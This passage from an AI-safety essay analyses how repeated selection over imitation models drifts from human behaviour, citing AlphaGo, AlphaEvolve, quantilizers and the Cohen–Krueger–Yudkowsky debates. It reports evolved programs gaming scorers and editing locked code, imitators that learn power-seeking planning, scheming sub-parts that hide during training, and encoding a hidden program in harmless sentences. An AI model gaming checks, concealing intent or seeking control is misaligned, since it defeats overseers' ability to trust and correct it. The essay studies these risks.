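$Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that made this move, $P$ is the probability that the imitating network gives it, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore tries likely human moves first, but their advantage shrinks as it tries them more. AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most.

The search needs a way to judge the positions it reaches, and AlphaGo used two. A second, much cruder imitator, also trained on human games, quickly played out the rest of the game, and a value network estimated the winner directly. To build the value network, the researchers copied the imitating network and trained the copy with rewards for winning games against earlier versions of itself. They then trained the value network on 30 million positions from games the copy played against itself.

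Tournaments at about five seconds a move show what each part contributed:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitating network alone, no search | 1517 |
| With search and play-outs | 2416 |
| With search and the value network | 2177 |
| With search and both | 2890 |

Search raised the rating by about 900 points without any reward-trained part, which put the program well above the best commercial one, rated 1929. Adding the value network brought it close to the European champion, Fan Hui, who was rated 2908. A version running on many machines reached 3140 and beat him five games to nil. The reward-trained copy of the imitator won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the search did worse when it used that copy to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the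 single best one.

So a mediocre imitator and a good score were enough for expert play. But the search lost the guarantee that best-of-$n$ provides, because AlphaGo's tree contains every legal move, and the search only takes longer to reach the moves humans are unlikely to play. With unlimited simulations, this kind of search converges on perfect play whatever the imitator predicts. That is harmless in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and nothing else matters. If an imitator of an engineer guided a search over all possible actions at the factory, it would have just as little influence on the result.

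### Evolutionary search

A tree search needs a list of moves and a simulator. Without them, an operator can feed the winners of one selection into the next, as breeders do. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which combines language models with automatic scoring to discover algorithms. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop:

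1. Start with a few simple programs that attempt the problem.
2. Show some of the better ones to a language model and ask for improved versions.
3. Run each new program and give it a score.
4. Let the high scorers serve as examples in the next round, and repeat.

The model's weights stay fixed, but its prompt changes each round to include programs kept from earlier rounds. If every round keeps the best of $n$ programs, the cap after $k$ rounds is $n^k$, as it is for selection at each step.

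Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For instance, it found slightly smaller Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction. Two other AI systems then proved one of the results and checked the proof formally. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels where standard ideas would suffice but nobody has had the time to find the right combination, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

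In most of these runs, each program searched for the mathematical object instead of constructing it directly, and had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best one it could. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. This inner search is ordinary computer optimization, and a limit on how far the program differs from what a human would write doesn't apply to the object that the program finds.

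Later work has used the approach widely. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that critical parts of Google's infrastructure run algorithms the system had optimized. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version to search for grids with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied it to a central problem in the theory of algorithms.

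It is less clear how much of the success comes from repeated selection. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that researchers usually compare evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of programs. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so one attempt uses about six times as much text as a fresh sample. The group replayed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, and gave independent sampling the same amount of text. Evolution was then at most 5% better on 12 of the 15 combinations. It led by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and sampling had mostly stopped improving, so longer runs would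 probably favour evolution. On most of these tasks, though, an operator could have had nearly the same result from one round of best-of-$n$, with a far smaller cap.

Repeated selection also spreads solutions that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of the five tasks, programs had to schedule 300 transactions, but the top-scoring program scheduled only three and scored five times as high as the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same trick. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the lead that the top scorer's method had over independent sampling fell from 406% to 2%.

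Other searches have gone wrong in similar ways:

- Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit tests that checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at certain points.
- A user in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that it had invented a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant.
- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model should drop from a limited memory. One high scorer did nothing, and the test never checked that the memory stayed within its limit. A later one altered code that was supposed to be locked.

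A cheat does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single selection, because it becomes the example from which the next programs are made. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one successful cheat can make the rest of the search meaningless. Its remedy is a second AI agent that reads each program and bars suspected cheats from serving as examples. AlphaEvolve's users had a similar agent check their scoring rules before a run. This caught common loopholes, but cheats still appeared often.

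An exact imitator of the engineer would resist to some extent. If the operator shows her copies a plan that disables the cut-off and asks for improvements, many of them will put the cut-off back. But if the score counts only running hours, those versions lose and are left out of the next round. Her corrections survive only if the judge rewards them, which is one more reason to use another copy of her as the judge.

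### Training on the winners

Drawing a thousand samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer to do the sampling during training instead. They collect the selected answers to many questions and train the model to produce such answers directly, which is a form of distillation. *BOND* (2024) does this by training a model to match the whole best-of-$n$ distribution. The trained model can then generate the samples for another round, as in the iterative scheme of *Faster WIND* (2024).

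The rounds compound quickly. If one draw from the original imitator scores no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)$, the best of $n$ does so with probability $F(y)^n$. If training reproduces that distribution perfectly and the developers take the best of $n$ again, it is $(F(y)^n)^n = F(y)^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds

$$F_k(y) = F(y)^{\,n^k}.$$

Six rounds of best-of-ten are therefore equivalent to picking the best of a million samples, although the developers draw only 60 for each question. If the engineer's once-in-a-million disaster scores highest, the trained model produces it 63% of the time after six rounds and almost always after a seventh.

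Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. After one round, the disaster appears in only about one winning answer in 100,000, so a training set of 10,000 answers will probably not contain it. The model then has to generalize from the answers it did see, which could make the disaster rarer than the formula predicts, or more common if the winning answers tend toward similar behavior. The formula still shows why a small $n$ gives no protection when the rounds repeat.

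Quantilizers have the same problem. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, an online essay, considers a scheme in which each round of quantilizing supplies the base distribution and the scoring rule for the next. If the original distribution has a chance $c$ of catastrophe, one round can raise it to at most $c/q$. After $k$ rounds the limit is $c/q^k$, which reaches 100% at the sixth round if $c$ is one in a million and $q = 0.1$. The essay suggests that if each round gets much better at recognizing catastrophes, the added risks could shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. But it doesn't argue that the improvement would be large enough. It also warns that the random pick may fall on a slightly bad scoring rule, which then selects worse rules in later rounds, with nothing to correct the process.

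### Why this is close to reinforcement learning

AlphaGo's training rules show how little separates the two. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. To imitate people, the researchers changed the weights in the direction

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $a$ is the move that a human made in position $s$. To train the network to win, they used its own moves and multiplied the same expression by $z$, which is $+1$ if it went on to win the game and $-1$ if it lost. Now suppose developers let a network play, throw away the lost games and train it to imitate its own moves in the rest. That is the second rule with $z = 1$ for a win and $0$ for a loss. Each update looks like imitation, but the score decides which behaviour the network imitates.

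The link also holds for where the training ends up. Reward training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)},$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

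$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \pi(y) \propto b(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

This short proof appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), among other places. Now compare best-of-$n$. If $u(y)$ is the rank of an answer, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it, best-of-$n$ multiplies the answer's probability by

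$$n\,u(y)^{n-1} = n\, e^{(n-1)\ln u(y)}.$$

That is exactly the reward-training solution with the logarithm of the rank as the reward and a penalty of $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. An operator who takes the best of ten gets the distribution that perfect reward training would reach with this reward and a penalty of one ninth. The main difference from ordinary reward training is that the logarithm of a rank can never exceed zero, which keeps the probability ratio below $n$. If the reward is instead a raw score with no upper limit, the ratio has no upper limit either.

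Best-of-$n$ is also close to optimal when measured by how often it beats the base model for a given KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the optimal procedure, which is again a form of penalized reward training, but with the rank itself as the reward. The best of ten samples beats a fresh sample 10 times in 11, at a divergence of 1.403 nats. The optimal procedure needs 1.398 nats to win as often.

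As outputs get longer, picking the best of many samples behaves more and more like penalized reward training, even when both use the raw score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for a simplified model of text, with $e^{m\delta}$ samples of length $m$, where $\delta$ is the divergence allowed per symbol. At a tenth of a nat per symbol, a text of 100 symbols would take about 22,000 samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to text sources where each symbol depends on earlier ones, which is a little closer to real language.

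The score used for selection can also come from the imitator's own probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that power sampling, which draws answers in proportion to $b(y)^\alpha$, has the same target as penalized reward training in which an answer's reward depends on how probable the model already finds it. The paper then trains the model to match that target, which avoids the slow sampling.

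All of these results measure the penalty from a fixed base distribution. If developers train for one round, treat the result as the new base and train again with the same penalty, the factors multiply, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto b(y)\, e^{k R(y)/\beta}.$$

Twenty rounds with penalty $\beta$ are thus equivalent to one round with penalty $\beta/20$. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns about this build-up in the training of image generators. The KL divergence between each round's model and the one before it can be small while the distance from the original human grows without limit.

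Selecting among an imitator's samples is therefore an alternative to reward training only as long as the model isn't trained on the selected samples. An operator who takes the best of 100 answers still has a model that imitates the engineer exactly, and can go back to asking it for a single answer. After several rounds of training on the selected answers, the model behaves differently even on questions where nobody selects among its answers.

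### Selection among copies

Operators can also select which copies to run. Suppose a company runs imitators of 1,000 different engineers and, each month, divides the next month's computing power in proportion to how many running hours each produced. One of the engineers cuts corners on safety, and each of her copies gains 10% more hours than the other engineers' copies do. Her share of the copies starts at 0.1%, passes half after just over six years and reaches 99% after ten. This happens even though every copy is still an exact imitation and no one in the company has asked for an engineer who cuts corners.

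If copies of person $i$ start with a share $b_i$ and grow by a factor $w_i$ each month, their share after $k$ months is proportional to $b_i e^{k \ln w_i}$. Reward training follows the same formula, with the growth rate $\ln w_i$ as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting shares that weakens every month.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how this kind of selection would affect emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. In his scenario, an emulation's owners would save its state regularly, find the moment when it was most productive, and start a fresh copy from that state for each short job. They could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. He applied the argument to intelligent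 software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Most people would object to being deleted when a job ends. Shulman therefore expected owners to favour emulations that didn't mind, and competition to spread them. If anyone can copy a worker, wages fall towards the cost of the hardware, and a group with even a modest advantage can outbid everyone else for that hardware. The likely winners are what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He also worried that competition would force owners to accept changes that make emulations more productive but risk insanity or altered values. Over time, the population could become one that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless.

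The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Species and human organizations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones, which suggests to him that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge, so an owner who keeps returning to a single template loses much of what the copies learned. He also argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination. An emulation could even agree, before anyone copies it, that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

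Hanson has the stronger argument about size, because cheap copying doesn't imply that there will be a very large group of copies with one set of values. But his alternative still involves selection. If copies run for as long as they can pay, whatever helps them pay becomes more common, and Hanson expects some selection for those who accept such terms peacefully. He also expects all the workers in some ranges of tasks to be copies of a single, intensively trained emulation, so whoever picks that emulation makes one selection that affects every later job.

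Restarting copies from a saved state limits drift over a long run, and Shulman suggests it for keeping them loyal, but it helps only partly. If the operators choose the saved state by its results, selection continues from one state to the next. They could instead decide in advance whom to copy and in what numbers, and keep to those numbers even when some copies turn out to be more productive. That reduces their output, and a competitor who doesn't do it will grow faster.

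### The short-output objection

Some critics think that even a single quantilizer is effectively an optimizer. They argue that, on any goal, a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ does about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to $n$ bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. Few safety researchers would trust a powerful optimizer just because its outputs were short, so the critics say that if the two are equivalent, nobody should trust a quantilizer either.

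One half of the proof shows that the short-output optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A fixed random-number generator is used to draw a numbered list of answers from the base distribution. About one answer in $2^n$ belongs to the top fraction, so the first $2^{n+3}$ answers should contain about eight such answers, with a chance of about one in 3,000 that they contain none. A number of $n+3$ bits can identify any answer in that part of the list. The optimizer can therefore output "carry out answer number $m$" for the best of them, and it will do so unless it finds something better.

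This half works for a human base distribution if the machine receiving the message can run the imitator. It is also fairly reassuring, because taking the best of 1,000 answers amounts to letting an optimizer send a ten-bit message that can only identify one of the answers the engineer might have given.

The critics' conclusion rests on the other half, that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the base distribution generates programs by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of length $\ell$ then has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The best program of at most $n$ bits has probability at least $2^{-n}$, which is enough to fill the quantilizer's top fraction. So everything the quantilizer can pick scores at least as high as that program.

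People don't write programs by tossing coins. Coin tosses would produce a particular 100-bit program, such as one that would keep the pump running by seizing control of the factory's network, with probability $2^{-100}$. The engineer would produce that program only if she thought of it and was willing to run it, and its shortness makes neither much more likely. She could, in principle, toss coins and run whatever came out. If she did that in one task out of a billion, the equivalence would still hold, but the optimizer would have about 30 fewer bits to work with. A quantilizer that keeps the top 0.1% has only about ten bits to begin with.

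The equivalence does hold for humans if one measures length with an ideal code for the engineer's behaviour. Such a code gives each answer $y$ about $\log_2(1/b(y))$ bits, so her usual answers get short codes and her strange ones get long codes. Both halves of the proof then work, and the quantilizer matches an optimizer that can do only what is reasonably likely for her, which is the restriction the operator wanted.

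This limit applies to each choice separately, however, so the bits add up when selection is repeated. Choosing among ten complete plans lets the score determine about 3 bits, while choosing among ten options at each of 20 steps lets it determine 66. Picking the best of 1,000 samples a thousand times comes to nearly 10,000 bits. That is enough to encode a program of more than a kilobyte in a series of choices between harmless sentences, if the score favours the sentences that encode it and whatever receives the text can decode it.

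## When the imitation is not exact

Best-of-$n$ and its milder variants limit how far an answer's probability can rise above its probability under the imitator. So far, we have assumed that this is the same as its probability under the engineer. A real imitator will differ from her a little, because it learns from a finite record of her work. The difference hardly matters when one copy answers one pump question, but it can matter a great deal over a long run, across many copies or after selection.

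### Errors over a long run

In a long run, the imitator's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the engineer would have got into herself. After its first error, it may be in a situation she never reached, with no examples to follow, and in the worst case it errs at every later step. A first error at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps then leads to $T-t+1$ errors in all, so the expected number of errors is at most

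$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

This is the classic bound for behaviour cloning, which means fitting a model to recorded actions. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the expected number of errors in a working day of 1,000 steps is at most 0.5. At 100 times human speed, the same day has 100,000 steps, and the bound rises to about 5,000 errors.

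Developers can reduce the loss from the imitator's errors by letting it act during training while the person notes what she would have done at each step. The imitator then learns how she would recover from the situations its errors lead to. If a single wrong action always adds little loss when she takes over afterwards, the expected loss grows only in proportion to $T$.

Plain behaviour cloning also does better than the classic bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study training with the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gave probability $p$ to the action the person took. If the person always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses one shared set of parameters for every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. If the total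 amount at stake is also fixed, that number need not grow with length at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between imitator and expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

The engineer doesn't meet the first condition, because she answers the pump question in four different ways. For people who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square of the run's length is sometimes unavoidable, though not if mistakes are easy enough to recover from. Their analysis also assumes demonstrations as long as the run, which nobody can record for a run of a thousand years.

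Base models face the same problem whenever they continue their own text. In an online discussion from the time of GPT-4, a commenter relayed an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each generated word takes a model slightly further from human writing. The commenter gave the example of a model analysing a chess game, which might write that a queen had been captured when it hadn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has little training text to guide it and continues as if the queen were gone. Another commenter replied that people misread positions too, but then notice and correct themselves. An imitator that has learned how the engineer corrects her mistakes should correct some of its own, though probably not the kinds she never makes.

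### One flaw in every copy

Suppose the engineer never confuses two units of pressure, but her imitator always does when a log comes from one manufacturer. A vote among a thousand copies will be unanimous for the wrong answer, and another copy that checks the result will miss the error, because they all share the weights that cause it.

Random errors also matter more in a large group. If each copy in a tree of 1,111,111 has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something the engineer never would, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. The result may still be fine if the copy that reads the strange answer rejects it.

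In imitative amplification, each model learns from a person who consults the previous model, and each round adds a new imitation error. A commenter raised this problem about the imitator that asks for help, and Cohen agreed that the errors would grow. He thought the guarantees for each round could be chained but would get weaker.

### Selection finds the difference

Let $\varepsilon$ now be the total variation distance between the engineer and her imitator on one question, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. One can pair $n$ of her answers with $n$ of the imitator's so that each pair matches with probability $1-\varepsilon$. All $n$ pairs match with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$, and the same scoring rule then picks the same winner from both. So for any set $B$ of bad answers,

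$$P(\text{imitator's best of } n \in B) \;\le\; P(\text{engineer's best of } n \in B) + n\varepsilon.$$

The extra risk can reach this limit when the score favours answers that only the imitator gives. Suppose the engineer would never flush the pump's waste into the drinking water, but the imitator recommends it once in 100,000 answers. If the score favours that answer, the best of 1,000 samples recommends it 1% of the time, and the best of 100,000 does so 63% of the time. Because the engineer's own rate is zero, the ratio between the two rates is infinite. If the operator makes a thousand selections in a row, each from 1,000 samples, $\varepsilon$ has to be far below one in a million for the limit to keep the total extra risk small.

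Ordinary training does little to remove such answers. The logarithmic loss heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something the person then does, but giving a total probability of 1 in 100,000 to things she never does raises the average loss by only about 0.00001 nats.

Rare harmful answers are also hard to detect by comparing the imitator's predictions with real behaviour. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky considered a predictor that moves a millionth of the probability from a person's real answers to harmful ones. Each real answer then shifts the odds against this predictor by a factor of only $1/(1-10^{-6})$, so it takes about 6.9 million answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. In his example a person takes a day to produce each answer, so this would take about 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could need only a small, fixed number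 of answers per bad predictor, under plausible assumptions, but he didn't describe such a method.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls his broader concern the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is often easy to check that a program does some task X, but much harder to check that whoever produced it was aiming only at X and not also at some harmful Y. In his example, a program would pass a test of solving a Rubik's Cube while also switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals.

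Exact imitation avoids the problem, because the program has only the properties that the imitated person's program would have. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to know how fast this protection disappears as the imitation gets worse, and his answer depends on the kind of error:

- If the imitator behaves exactly like Christiano, only 5 IQ points duller, and the developers know for certain that this is the only difference, he thinks the protection is still pretty good. A slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide phone signals in a cube solver.
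- If the imitator merely passes a Turing test, so that people can't tell it from a human, there is no protection against any Y that people can't detect.
- If its outputs are close to the human's only by some numerical measure of distance, he expects the protection to fail quickly against a clever adversary, since a tiny change may be all that Y requires.

The case of the duller Christiano is reassuring mostly because Yudkowsky stipulates that the developers know what the error is. Real developers would have test results instead, which puts them closer to the Turing test case. Selection widens the difference between the two cases. The best of 1,000 answers from the duller Christiano is still something a duller Christiano would say, but the best of 1,000 from the imitator that passes the Turing test may have been selected because of a Y that a human judge can't see.

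Yudkowsky also thinks it is harder to imitate a person exactly than to outperform them. Beating an old Go master is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference, and people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that can imitate someone very closely may therefore be more capable than that person, so its errors could be clever ones. Cohen is less worried about the relative difficulty, because an AI trying to take over the world would also have to predict how people reason.

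Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought perfect imitation implausible and said his plan didn't rely on it. He hopes instead to have a smarter overseer examine each agent, with some access to how the agent reached its answer, so the overseer can recognize an action chosen for a harmful side effect. He also hopes to find the situations in which an agent is especially likely to behave badly, or to prove there are none. The imitating agents would still make plenty of mistakes, but he wants those mistakes to make them less competent without making them dangerous.

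He considers both problems hard, and said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible. His reply answers Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect imitation, but it makes safety depend mostly on oversight instead of imitation. An operator who relies on it can no longer argue that the system is safe because the person it imitates is safe.

### Krueger's planner

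In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger described a more specific error. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but not exactly as they do. In his example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, or can want only so much of anything. An imitator that learned her planning without that limit might seek power that she would never seek. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered, and acknowledged that an approximate imitation might be good enough.

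Cohen and Hutter answered him in their paper on the safety of imitation, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025. They restate his argument roughly as follows:

1. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some recorded human actions will therefore be that they achieve X optimally.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
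4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity, to make sure of it.

They reject step 2 because no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that step 4 needs. A researcher who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but she is not a planner that would seize the world to get the wording right. They reject step 3 because a predictor has to account for all its data, and a theory in which people act like ordinary humans except in a few contexts where they act optimally would be oddly complicated. They expect an advanced learner to correct a wrong explanation if a small change would make it better.

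Krueger doubts that real training compares explanations so thoroughly. In an online exchange with Cohen, he called a version of this rebuttal "a very good argument", but he pictured a neural network learning through a series of sudden insights. It might discover planning first and only later discover that people plan within limits and with shortcuts, and it would be dangerous in between. So he questions the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well, at least while it is still learning. If developers knew when that dangerous period ended, they could avoid acting on the network's outputs until then.

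The rebuttal seems strong against superhuman planning. A superhuman planner would win the chess games that the person lost and solve the problems she gave up on, so ordinary records of her behaviour are full of evidence against it. They are much weaker evidence against a planner with her abilities and slightly larger ambitions, because she has had few chances to act on large ambitions. Cohen granted in the exchange that the data might not rule out human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal, but thought it wouldn't cause a catastrophe. He is probably right about one copy running at human speed. But a million copies at 100 times human speed would have opportunities that nobody in the training data had, and small differences in ambition could then lead to very different behaviour.

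Selection creates a further problem, because the rebuttal shows at most that dangerous planning is improbable. Suppose that after training, the imitator gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the engineer is a planner without limits. At each step of a task, the planner would always take the option that gains the most running hours, while the engineer takes it one time in ten. An operator who keeps the best of 50 samples at each step gets this option 99.5% of the time. If the imitator treats the steps so far as evidence of who is acting, each selected step multiplies the odds of the planner by ten. After six such steps, the imitator gives the planner and the engineer equal weight, although the engineer might have taken any one of those steps herself.

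Cohen and Hutter defend only systems that imitate, so they don't claim that their argument covers this. They also discuss an imitator that contains a scheming part, which lets the imitation through during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. They reply that a part which only ever lets the imitation through adds nothing to its accuracy, so further training should gradually remove it. They hedge this reply because it depends on the network's design. If the reply is wrong, tests during training would find no error.

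### Close to the imitator, far from the human

The KL penalty in reward training and the limit on best-of-$n$ both measure distance from a learned imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a procedure can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the human. Suppose the engineer never does a certain thing and the imitator does it one time in 200. Imitation training measures the divergence from her to the imitator, which is only 0.005 nats. A procedure that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer, because it sometimes does what she never does.

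Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a variant $\nu'$ that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ first happens, and from then on predicts actions that score close to the maximum on some goal. If the program for $\nu'$ is $\Delta$ bits longer, it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. Until $E$ happens, data on the person can't distinguish the two. So when $E$ happens, the imitator still gives the maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and a reward-trained system can switch to that behaviour while diverging from the imitator by a total of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

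$\Delta$ is small when both the goal and the event are simple to describe. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the switch would require a divergence of about 21 nats, and a single best-of-$n$ selection would need around a billion samples to find it. But choosing the best of ten options at each of 20 steps allows a divergence of up to 28 nats, which could be enough if the score favoured the switch at every step.

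More training data helps little. Simple events stop being unprecedented once they have happened, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, a base model close to the best available at the time, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with rewards for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as rated by another model, and capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were rated neutral, which earned half the maximum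 reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral was likely to continue the silence once both sides had fallen into it. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only part of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats, which best-of-$n$ reaches at about 60,000 samples, corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model of them. This is a guess about the training data, and they note that the theorem concerns an idealized learner. But the experiment does show that a small divergence can turn a base model towards simple and unhelpful behaviour. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Spreading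 the same 20 nats over a longer conversation made silence more frequent, so developers should watch the total divergence as well as the average per word.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to start from the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which lets the person decide when its shortlisted hypotheses about her disagree. A hypothesis makes the shortlist if its current weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. The imitator takes action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

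$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{shortlist}} \pi'(a \mid h),$$

and asks her with the remaining probability, $\theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h)$.

The true description of the person has to be among the hypotheses. If it starts with weight $w$, it stays on the shortlist for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, so developers have to estimate $w$ and should set $\alpha$ well below it. As long as the true description is on the shortlist, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. For behaviour over a whole run, the guarantee also requires that the world and the person respond the same way no matter who chose the earlier actions.

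This also restores the limit on selection. If an operator draws $n$ answers and ignores the draws on which the imitator would ask the engineer, each draw gives answer $y$ with probability at most $b(y)$, the real engineer's probability of giving it. The best of $n$ is therefore $y$ with probability at most $n\,b(y)$. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL divergence, that any policy is at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator. The imitator also learns only from actions the engineer chose, so its own selected steps can't lead it to model her as a planner without limits.

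The price is her time. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The requests may never stop, but they become rarer. The bound is extremely loose. In the travel-agency example, there are 17 possible actions, $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$, and $w$ is about one in 530,000 if all hypotheses start with equal weight. The right-hand side is then about $2 \times 10^{50}$, though the imitator asked only about 487 times in 32,768 steps.

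The bound on bad events over a whole run is just as loose. In that example, it is informative only for events that the woman would cause with a probability below one in a number with more than $10^{19}$ digits. Cohen and colleagues suggest that starting with a period of pure observation could raise $w$, which would allow a larger $\alpha$ and tighter bounds. For now, the proof is useful mainly for things that the person would never do. The good results in the example are better evidence for the method than the numbers in the theorem are.

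Even a few requests for the woman's help reduce the gain from speed. If she takes a minute over each decision, all 32,768 take her 546 hours. An imitator that works at 100 times her speed but asks her 487 times needs about 13.5 hours, and spends eight of them waiting for her. Overall it is 40 times as fast as she is instead of 100, and it needs someone on call throughout.

Nobody has built a practical version for large models. A critic pointed out to Cohen that a neural network represents one hypothesis at a time, so developers would have to train and run many networks and compare them. Networks trained in the same way may also share a flaw, in which case their agreement proves little. And if no hypothesis is right about everything, a good one may drop off the list because it gets a detail wrong. In the critic's example, a harmless model of a woman called Sally is right about her views on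 flowers, and a harmful one is right about her views on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes a big part of her life, the harmless model may drop off the list.

Cohen replied that a harmless model that understands butter should be available too, and that a capable learner would combine what its hypotheses know. He considers a practical version a hard but clearly defined problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of networks as a possible first step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers every serious possibility. A group of 100 networks would also need about 100 times as much computing power as a single network, enough to run the single network 100 times faster.
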